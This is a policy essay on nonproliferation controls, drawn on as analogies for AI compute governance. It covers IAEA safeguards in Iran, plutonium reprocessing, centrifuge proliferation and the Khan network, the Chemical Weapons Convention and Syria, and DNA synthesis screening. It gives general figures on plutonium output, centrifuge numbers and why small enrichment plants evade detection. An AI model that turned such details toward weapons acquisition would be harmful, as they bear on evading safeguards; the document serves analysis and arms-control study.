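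Nobody has since shown what happened to the uranium. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and machinery and promised to explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The traffic might have been unrelated to the uranium. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and by June the agency could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stock.

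The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", which a later visit would not automatically restore. Suppose inspectors returned and found 400 of the 440.9 kg. The missing 41 kg, almost exactly enough for one bomb, might have leaked from a bombed container or might be in a warehouse. To find out what happened to it, inspectors would need the wreckage, the operating records and a lot of help from Iran.

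The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favors strong pressure on Iran, gives a more confident account of the strikes in *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). It credits the strikes with preventing Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and says Iran is not believed to have recovered its uranium from the bombed sites. But it says nobody knows whether the stock survived. The strikes clearly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich, but if the 60% uranium survived, Iran may need only a small plant to finish enriching it.

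Iran may have such a plant. On June 12, 2025, the day before the bombing, it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see the plant the next day but still have not. In November 2026 the agency reported that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels.

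Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026, but it is among the least worrying sites in Iran because it runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* that by November the IAEA had gone 17 months without checking the country's highly enriched uranium, although its guidelines call for monthly checks.

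Iran answered that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also raised the confidentiality of what inspectors learn. The IAEA holds that no state may suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. That seems legally right, but Iran's worry about confidentiality points to a real weakness, because an accurate list of where a country keeps its uranium helps both inspectors and anyone planning to bomb the sites.

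In September 2026 the IAEA's governing board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, complained that the board had repeatedly put this off since June 2025. China and Russia voted against, and both can veto any Security Council penalties. Baruch foresaw this difficulty in 1946 and wanted to deny the great powers a veto over punishing violators.

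Negotiators have since bargained over both enrichment capacity and uranium stocks. In October the American vice president, JD Vance, demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, without saying how large. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. If the 60% stock survives and stays in Iran, even a steep cut in capacity might leave enough to enrich that stock to weapons grade.

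### Plutonium, the second route

Even perfect controls on enrichment would leave plutonium as another source of bomb material. In a reactor, uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, a chemical plant can separate it from the used fuel without sorting isotopes, a step known as reprocessing. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state with one can skip enrichment altogether.

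Such a reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At 40 megawatts, it would make about 10 kg in a year with 250 days of operation, a little more than one significant quantity. Iran's heavy-water reactor at Khondab was originally designed for about that power. It was still under construction when the 2025 strikes damaged it.

The hard steps on this route are running a suitable reactor and reprocessing the fuel. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, which makes it difficult to steal and handle, and its plutonium can't be used in a bomb until someone extracts it. The IAEA therefore checks used fuel every three months but separated plutonium every month. In one of the IAEA's example acquisition paths, a state diverts declared used fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility, and turns the plutonium into metal at a site inspectors don't know about. A state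 could also secretly put undeclared uranium in a reactor under safeguards and remove it once some of it had turned into plutonium.

Large reprocessing plants still have the accounting problem that worried the UN commission in 1946. If a plant separates 8 tons of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Better bookkeeping alone will not reveal a loss of 8 kg, but seals, cameras and constant inspection can make a diversion much harder to hide.

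The IAEA has also lost oversight of this route in Iran. It can no longer monitor the shielded rooms where workers handle radioactive material at two Tehran facilities, or the laboratory where Iran did plutonium separation experiments in the 1990s. These sites are a smaller worry than the enriched uranium, but the IAEA cannot confirm whether any reprocessing is going on there.

### Existing stocks and the cutoff treaty

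Safeguards cover very little of the world's bomb material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by a group of independent experts called the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), breaks down the world's stocks at the start of 2025. The totals were close to those for 2022. The uranium figures exclude material that has already been in a reactor.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
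|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 tons | 140 tons |
| Not available for weapons | 140 tons | 430 tons |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | about 8 tons | 165 tons |

International safeguards cover less than 1% of the world's highly enriched uranium and about 29% of its plutonium. Most of the rest belongs to countries with nuclear weapons, and the NPT does not require those countries to place it under safeguards.

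In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a verifiable treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. The task of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Negotiations have never properly started, largely because members disagree about how the treaty should treat existing stocks.

The United States and some other nuclear powers wanted a treaty that covered only future production. They would give up little under such a treaty. Russia has about 88 tons of plutonium in or available for weapons and the United States has 38 tons, and neither needs more. India and Pakistan are still producing material for military use, and IPFM estimates that each has less than a ton of plutonium in or available for weapons. Pakistan argues that a simple cutoff would leave it permanently inferior to India, and it has blocked negotiations since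 2009.

Pakistan's position suits a country that wants to keep producing, but it has some basis. India also owns about 10 tons of plutonium from power reactors, with only 0.4 tons under IAEA safeguards, and a ban on new production for weapons would not affect this stock. IPFM does not count it as directly available for weapons, because India uses it to fuel its first breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. But the IAEA's 8 kg figure also applies to plutonium from power reactors, so 10 tons is 1,250 significant quantities.

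In 1995, Canada's ambassador Gerald Shannon drafted wording that let delegations raise the subject of existing stocks during negotiations without promising that the cutoff treaty would cover them. This was enough for them to agree on a mandate, but not on a treaty. If the treaty covered stocks, the nuclear powers would have to reveal how much they hold and let inspectors near material whose shape or composition is secret, so they might refuse to join. A cutoff without stocks would still help by bringing inspectors into enrichment and reprocessing plants in nuclear-armed states and stopping the total from growing, but it would not prevent governments from building bombs with material they already have.

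Declarations that material is surplus have also proved reversible. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States pledged to keep some of their military plutonium out of weapons permanently, and agreed to dispose of part of it. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme for diluting and burying surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. Russia formally left the disposal agreement that October. According to IPFM, France has said explicitly that it will make new weapons, as necessary, from the material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

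## The gas centrifuge and the spread of enrichment

The board behind the 1946 American plan expected enrichment plants to stay enormous, though it warned that no law of nature required them to. Within about twenty years, the gas centrifuge made small plants possible.

A centrifuge spins uranium, in the form of a gas, so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge instead pushed the gas through porous barriers, which took much more machinery because each pass separated the isotopes far less. One pass through a barrier changes the ratio of the two isotopes by at most 0.4%, while one pass through a centrifuge typically changes it by 20% to 50% (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*).

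In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp compares Oak Ridge with a small plant that uses centrifuges of the kind available by the 1960s. Milan reproduces the passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
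| Size | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | Nearly three times as much as Detroit | One diesel generator |

The small plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

The table makes Oak Ridge look slightly worse than it should, because the plant was built to supply more than one bomb a year. But a newcomer who wanted only one bomb could not build a tiny diffusion plant, because even a small amount of gas has to make the same long series of passes. The centrifuge is therefore close to the cheap second process in the invented example near the start, which made control of the expensive process worthless.

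### Why a small plant is hard to find

Diffusion plants use about 10,000 watts of power per square meter, according to Wood and his co-authors, and most of that ends up as heat. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, roughly as much as a food-service building, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. From outside, it can look like any other industrial building. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and the gas that does leak can't be detected more than a few kilometers away. Air sampling can confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but it isn't a practical way to search a whole country.

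Secret centrifuge programs often become known because someone discloses them. Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years when, in August 2002, a group of Iranian dissidents revealed the plant it was building at Natanz.

Governments could try to get around the detection problem by restricting who may own centrifuges, but centrifuges are also the cheapest way to make fuel for power reactors. A plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Ferguson, in *Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power Programs*, writes that a country generally needs more than eight large reactors before its own fuel plant makes economic sense, so a plant in a country with one or two would look suspicious. But Wood and colleagues calculate that even if domestic enrichment cost three times the market price, it would add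 less than 10% to the cost of nuclear power, so a government can plausibly justify the expense as insurance against a supplier cutting it off.

### From the Netherlands to Pakistan and beyond

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war who had helped make the modern centrifuge reliable in the Soviet Union, brought his knowledge of it out when he was released in 1956. American intelligence agents found him, and he was eventually persuaded to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. New centrifuges followed in the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. In 1971, firms from the three European countries founded a joint company, Urenco, to sell enrichment services, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts.

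Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working for Urenco in the Netherlands when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. He copied centrifuge blueprints, took them to Pakistan, and used his European contacts to help build an enrichment plant. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, dates Pakistan's first low-level enrichment to 1978 and its first highly enriched uranium to 1983. Even with stolen blueprints and a network of suppliers, Pakistan took about nine years from the Indian test to produce highly enriched uranium.

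Khan then began selling old Pakistani parts and blueprints. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987. Iraq turned him down because it feared a trap. North Korea was reportedly in touch with him by 2002. Investigators had found no enrichment plant there by mid-2008, but North Korea showed one to American visitors in 2010.

Libya was slower to buy centrifuge technology, according to the IAEA findings described in Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Khan offered it in 1984, but the Libyans thought they lacked the scientists and industry to use it. They agreed on a purchase around 1990, then backed out of taking complete machines because they felt Khan's information was not worth what they had paid. The deals that led to deliveries did not begin until 1995.

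Export controls had worked against Libya before. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* reports that in 1973 the French government blocked Libya from buying 20 calutrons, an older type of enrichment machine, from the French company Thomson-CSF. That was a single large order with an obvious purpose, but thirty years later Libya was buying from manufacturers in Asia and Europe, and many of the goods went through Dubai. In October 2003 the authorities seized centrifuge parts, made to order in Malaysia, from a German cargo ship, and in December Libya gave up its programme. Zawya (2004) quoted David Albright, who ran a Washington institute that tracks nuclear programmes, calling the affair "a major failure of export controls".

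### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

Kemp thinks that many countries no longer need a supplier like Khan to build centrifuges, and that tightening export controls in response to the Khan network would miss this larger change.

He studied the history of centrifuge programmes, worked out what the basic machine requires, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. His abstract gives a figure of twenty countries, and his *3 Questions* interview with MIT News gives 21 programmes. Both can be right, since a country can have more than one programme.

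Kemp concluded that technology was once a barrier, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The machine stayed the same, while ordinary engineering and manufacturing improved enough to produce it. By his account, nearly any state can now make the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop.

There is fairly good evidence that states can develop centrifuges with few resources and without outside help. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites a study which found that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. But Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the same study, gives a count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Australia's programme began with two engineers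 and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

Kemp also draws on studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. A declassified American report from the Cold War sorted countries into three groups by technical skill and industry, and judged that those without a weapons programme could enrich uranium in a small centrifuge plant. The interviews are probably weaker evidence, since the former director of a national programme has little reason to emphasise what he got from abroad.

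Kemp would keep some controls because they can still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and still matter for routes to a bomb that don't use centrifuges. Limiting centrifuge performance matters because it greatly affects how many machines a bomb program needs. Early Urenco machines did 1 SWU of enrichment work a year or less, and by 2004 the best were approaching 100. Making one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium in a year takes more than 5,000 of the early machines but 50 or 60 of the later ones.

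His main recommendation, though, is to do more to address the reasons states want the bomb. If a state faces a security threat, other countries would have to reduce it. If a state wants status, he suggests strengthening the stigma against nuclear weapons, so that people vilify a leader who seeks them instead of admiring him. Centrifuges have also become a status symbol, as Kemp and his co-authors noted in 2008, and this is partly why the governments of Pakistan and Iran won wide support at home for their programmes.

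### Who needs foreign help?

Carnegie's (2010) summary of an event with Albright and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig presents the opposite view, that those who pursue nuclear weapons "rarely generate programs on their own". Other states, companies and smugglers help them.

Kroenig and Albright appear to contradict Kemp's count because they are describing a different group of countries. Kemp counts every country that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, which never built a bomb, while Kroenig and Albright discuss those that set out to get one. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, finds that every state that pursued the bomb combined several routes to it, and that nuclear trade helped eight of the ten states that have succeeded. Some of that trade was in reactors and plutonium technology, to which Kemp's argument doesn't apply.

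It may be true both that most industrial countries could build centrifuges alone and that the ones that most wanted a bomb usually had help. It is harder to say whether those countries would have succeeded without help, which can save years even when it isn't necessary.

Iraq is the best evidence that supply matters. It began its centrifuge programme in 1987 and made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped. By the start of the 1991 war, it had built and tested a modified version of an old Urenco design. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, adds that the official in charge, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help from abroad. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

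### What Libya could not buy

Libya had money, designs, equipment and, Albright said, "real time" access to experts. It still got nowhere.

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses definitions from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy it. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so documents can't fully convey it. Engineers can read a part's dimensions from a blueprint, but to get a feel for why a machine is shaking, they have to work on such machines, ideally next to someone who already knows. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, calls tacit knowledge the "less apparent component" of a weapons programme, alongside the obvious ones such as fissile material, physicists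 and money.

Libya's problems went well beyond the technical difficulty of centrifuges. Its scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s "with zero results", in Braut-Hegghammer's words. Some often didn't come to work, and the government couldn't easily fire them because it had so few scientists. The phones and photocopiers failed. Staff left some equipment in its packaging for fear that the unsteady power supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes. When the programme ended, an American official said much of the equipment was still in shipping crates.

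Braut-Hegghammer blames the way Libya was run. Muammar Gaddafi dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s to concentrate power in himself, and those that remained could not plan or check a complicated project. Saddam's government in Iraq had the opposite problem, with too many competing agencies. In 1985 Saddam's scientists promised a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, and nobody wanted to tell him when they fell behind.

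Kemp largely accepts this. He told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and he named Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions held them back. Controls can make such weaknesses worse. A competent organization that can't buy a part will design a substitute and spend some months getting it to work, while a chaotic one may never manage it. This suggests that controls hinder badly run states the most, although well-run states are more likely to succeed.

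Tacit knowledge is also not a reliable chokepoint. Although it can't be downloaded, the people who have it can be hired, as the cases of Zippe and Iraq's German engineers show.

### What a delay is worth

If controls can only slow a determined state down, their value depends on what happens in the extra time. Delay may do more than postpone a bomb, because Koch's research suggests that governments don't always pursue a programme to the end. She treats programmes as a series of decisions to speed up or slow down. Pakistan started in 1972, sped up in 1975 and 1977, slowed down in 1989 when its leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack, and sped up again in 2007.

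Koch finds that the pace depends heavily on domestic institutions: governments with independent nuclear agencies are more likely to accelerate, and those with weak civilian control over the military are less likely to. Her later book, *Nuclear Decisions*, gives equal weight to how permissive the outside world is, according to the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024).

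A government can change its mind at each of those decisions, and a longer programme has more of them. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, finds a similar idea in political scientist Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*, which recommends delaying programmes to allow time for political change, and also trying to break up the domestic consensus behind them. On this view, supply controls and efforts to change motives support each other. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* likewise argues that controls on AI provide only a limited window, because falling costs keep increasing the number of actors who would want a given capability.

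Iraq's programme shows how much a delay of a few years can matter. It was late mainly because of infighting, and the war ended it before it was finished.

Controls can also make a weapons programme harder to detect. According to a second interview by MIT News, American intelligence on North Korea relied largely on counting visible imports, and policymakers presumed that the country could not organize advanced research of its own. If an embargo pushes a country into making its own parts, it also eliminates the purchases that would have revealed the programme.

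### Why so few states have the bomb

Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. One of the ten, South Africa, gave them up. If Kemp is right, enrichment was becoming easy in the same decades that new nuclear states became rarer, so growing difficulty in making the material can't explain the slowdown.

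Gheorghe credits the great powers with restraining suppliers. When suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other and get better technology with fewer conditions. In the early Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to each other to prevent this. Once relations improved, they could restrain the suppliers together, and after 1991 the United States could do much of this alone.

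Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, credits the threat of sanctions with deterring nuclear weapons programs. A government that depends on American trade and protection will expect to be punished and never start a program, so it doesn't appear in the record as a success. Those that go ahead are disproportionately the ones with little to lose, which makes sanctions look ineffective when judged only by the countries the United States has punished. Miller's argument is hard to check because, if it is right, the best evidence for it will be missing, but the mechanism is plausible. It is also closer to Kemp's position than to a defense of export controls, since sanctions work by changing what a government wants to do rather than its ability to build centrifuges.

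Jenkins gives more credit to the NPT. He thinks its members see a shared interest in avoiding an arms race with their neighbors. He counts nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and says all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, by choice or persuasion, well short of building a bomb. His count must leave out North Korea, which was a member until 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

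Italy, Sweden and others developed centrifuges and built no weapons, so a lack of enrichment technology can't have stopped them. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, finds that over five decades, states able to make fissile material have mostly delayed building a weapon or done without one. Kemp attributes such countries' restraint to the good economic and security ties they stood to lose and, often, the lack of a serious enemy. But a government can change its mind, and it will still have the centrifuges.

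The countries that never tried are harder to interpret. Some had no wish for a bomb, and others may have wanted one but expected controls or sanctions to make the attempt too slow or too expensive. These two groups are hard to tell apart because neither left an attempt to study. In statistical work covering every country since 1939, Koch finds that the strongest predictors of whether a state starts a programme are having a nuclear-armed or nuclear-seeking rival and having prior experience with reactors. This suggests that motive and capacity both matter, but it doesn't measure how much outside controls contributed. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian nuclear programmes also bring political constraints that offset the extra capacity.

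The explanations are even harder to separate because the NPT, the suppliers' export rules, American sanctions threats and the easier centrifuge all arrived within about twenty years, and ten nuclear states are too few to distinguish their effects statistically. The next few decades may provide better evidence. Gheorghe expects rivalry among several great powers to weaken their control over suppliers and lead to more nuclear states. If their control weakens but the number stays near ten, restraint will look like the better explanation.

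## Chemical weapons, whose ingredients are in common use

Unlike highly enriched uranium, many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods. Factories use them in bulk to make pesticides, plastics, medicines and flame retardants, so outsiders can't tell whether a use is permitted just by identifying the chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 members, therefore bans toxic chemicals based on their intended use and adds controls on a limited number of specific chemicals.

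### A ban based on purpose

The key definitions are in Article II of the treaty, published by its inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A toxic chemical is any chemical that, through its action on life processes, can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in making one. Both count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

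The treaty permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel, and law enforcement, including riot control.

Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It is an end-use control, which limits what people may do with a thing, or who may have it, whatever the thing is. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and a city can buy as much as it needs to clean its water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if a soldier puts it in a cylinder to gas a town. The condition about quantities helps inspectors because they can't see an intention, but they can notice that a small pesticide company has bought fifty years' supply of one ingredient.

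The criterion also covers chemicals that no list mentions. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. No Novichok was on the treaty's lists at the time, but the agent still counted as a chemical weapon under the criterion. Members added such agents to the strictest list the following year.

Tear gas shows what happens when a control relies on the criterion alone. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that the criterion applies to every riot control agent, so police may use tear gas but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that laboratories had three times found CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine collected near the front line.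 Ukraine had asked only what the chemical was, so the OPCW did not investigate who had used it. Governments must declare which riot control agents they hold, but they don't have to accept regular inspections of them, so the OPCW can't verify that the gas is only for the police. A breach is likely to be discovered only after someone has used the gas. Rules on what people may do with an AI model raise a similar problem.

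### Lists and thresholds

The convention partly controls inputs through three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Companies that handle more than a certain amount of a listed chemical in a year must declare it to their government, which passes the information to the OPCW. Plants that handle larger amounts are subject to inspection.

| Category | What it covers | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
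|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons agents and related chemicals with little or no other use | Nearly any production | Any declared production facility |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and precursors that industry uses in large quantities | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
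| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The inspection thresholds appear in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide from the UK National Authority (UKNA), which applies the treaty in Britain. India's equivalent, the NACWC, says inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. A country may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

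The last row covers plants that may never have handled a weapons ingredient, because their equipment could make one. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists repurposed civilian plants and small purpose-built laboratories among the ways chemical weapons could return. A threshold of 200 tonnes will cover many of the plants but none of the small laboratories.

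Judging by British figures, the schedules appear to cover little of the chemical industry. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that nine organisations declared Schedule 2 chemicals above the threshold in 2025 and none declared Schedule 3 chemicals, while 66 declared unscheduled organic chemicals. Most of the British plants that matter to the OPCW are therefore declared because of what they could make.

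### What inspectors check at a civilian plant

Inspectors have to verify that the company's declaration is consistent with what they find, that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited purposes. A team usually has two to four people. The company first briefs them, because they know little about its processes in advance. They then tour the site, compare its records with the declaration, and occasionally take samples. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection that can last 96 hours. Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants get five days' notice of an inspection that can last 24 hours.

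Chemical inspections are much lighter than the accounting for uranium and plutonium. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections and six sampling missions worldwide in 2025, and intends to carry out 241 inspections in 2027. Britain received three inspections in 2025 at plants making unscheduled chemicals. At that rate, the 66 organisations that declared such chemicals could each expect a visit about once every 22 years.

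Even rare visits have some value, because a government hiding weapons work in a declared plant would have to falsify records and remove the traces at short notice. But it would probably do better to use an undeclared site.

### National law and challenge inspections

The treaty binds governments, but companies, universities and individuals own most of the chemicals, so each member has to pass laws that bind them too. Britain collects information from about 350 organisations a year and requires a licence for Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2025, 11 organisations received one. By November 2025, 131 members had comprehensive laws, while 62 had partial ones or none. In some of those, a trader who knowingly supplied a weapons maker might not be breaking any local law.

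The convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which any member can request anywhere in another member's territory. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, so no single great power has a veto.

No government had ever requested a challenge inspection when the UKNA wrote its guide. The OPCW's staff cannot open a case themselves, so a government must be willing to make the accusation. If inspectors then find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may have revealed what its intelligence services know. These risks are probably a large part of why governments have preferred to raise their suspicions in private.

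### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

In the early 1980s, very few export controls covered chemicals. Iraq, then at war with Iran, bought precursors and factory equipment from Western companies through ordinary trade, partly in the name of a state pesticide enterprise. Pesticide factories need similar supplies, so an honest exporter might not have found the orders suspicious. Other suppliers knew the goods were for weapons. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with more than 1,000 tons of an ingredient for mustard gas.

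After UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks on Iranian territory in 1984, several countries restricted sales of precursors. Their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed that exporters align their lists, and 15 countries met in Brussels in 1985. The resulting Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Its members share common lists of precursors, chemical plant equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and equipment for handling them.

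The group is informal. Its members require a license to export a listed item, and they agree to refuse the license if they think the buyer wants the item for a weapon. Before approving a sale that another member has refused, they consult that member. Officials therefore judge each sale of a listed item by its likely end use rather than banning all such sales.

Van Anraat's shipments continued until 1988, three years after the group's first meeting, and Iraq began building plants to make its own precursors. China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, is not a member, though it controls many of the same chemicals. Some developing countries object that the group restricts trade with states that have joined the convention and accepted inspections. Iraq's purchases show that, without export controls, a government could buy much of what it needed for a chemical arsenal on the open market.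 They are weaker evidence that controls would have stopped Iraq rather than made its programme slower and more expensive.

### The declared stockpiles

On July 7, 2023, the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. Treaty members had now destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in a factsheet that the treaty gave members ten years from its entry into force, so the original deadline was 2007.

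A purpose-based rule works well on finished weapons. A shell full of nerve agent has no permitted purpose, so nobody has to argue about what its owner intends. The rule also let governments give up their arsenals without giving up their chemical industries, which must have made the treaty easier to join. But the rule was not the only reason they disarmed. In 1985, twelve years before the convention took effect, Congress ordered the American army to destroy most of its stock, so the largest possessors were already losing interest in these weapons.

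### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. Other countries helped to remove and destroy the stockpile, and inspectors confirmed that the facilities had been destroyed too. But Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything. It attacked civilians in Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, and a chlorine attack on Douma followed in 2018 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The OPCW has identified Syrian forces as the perpetrators of several chemical attacks.

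The inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years. By May 2026 they had listed 26 issues and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Other governments did little about it. Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation. In 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, and Syria ignored the deadline. Members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack.

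The big discoveries came only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government began to cooperate. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the bombs match those from the Khan Shaykhun attack, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August it verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

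Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others were involved. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted his country could ever produce a completely accurate declaration. Russia's delegate, by contrast, questioned the discoveries and accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

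Sarin is on Schedule 1, so Syria's hidden stock broke the rules on listed chemicals as well as the general ban. A treaty based only on lists would have failed in the same way, because the weakness was in finding undeclared weapons and punishing the government that hid them. Listing chlorine would hardly have helped even in principle, since Syria needed it to treat drinking water. The general purpose criterion made the chlorine attack illegal and gave investigators grounds to pursue those responsible, but it did not physically prevent them from carrying it out.

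### Gene synthesis as a chokepoint in biology

Biological weapons are similarly hard to control, because laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicine and research, and a small sample of a pathogen can multiply. Some governments and researchers have proposed a chokepoint at the companies that make DNA to order. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is, and many already do so voluntarily. An American framework from 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty in the EU, subject to approval by the European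 Parliament and member governments. Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it, could weaken this chokepoint as they improve. Any screening of DNA made this way would have to happen inside the machine or when someone buys it.

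## Large-scale pretraining and the chips it needs

Training a leading AI model from scratch requires tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, buildings to house them, and enough electricity to run them. Running or adapting the finished model takes far less. This difference is the main reason people compare AI training with uranium enrichment.

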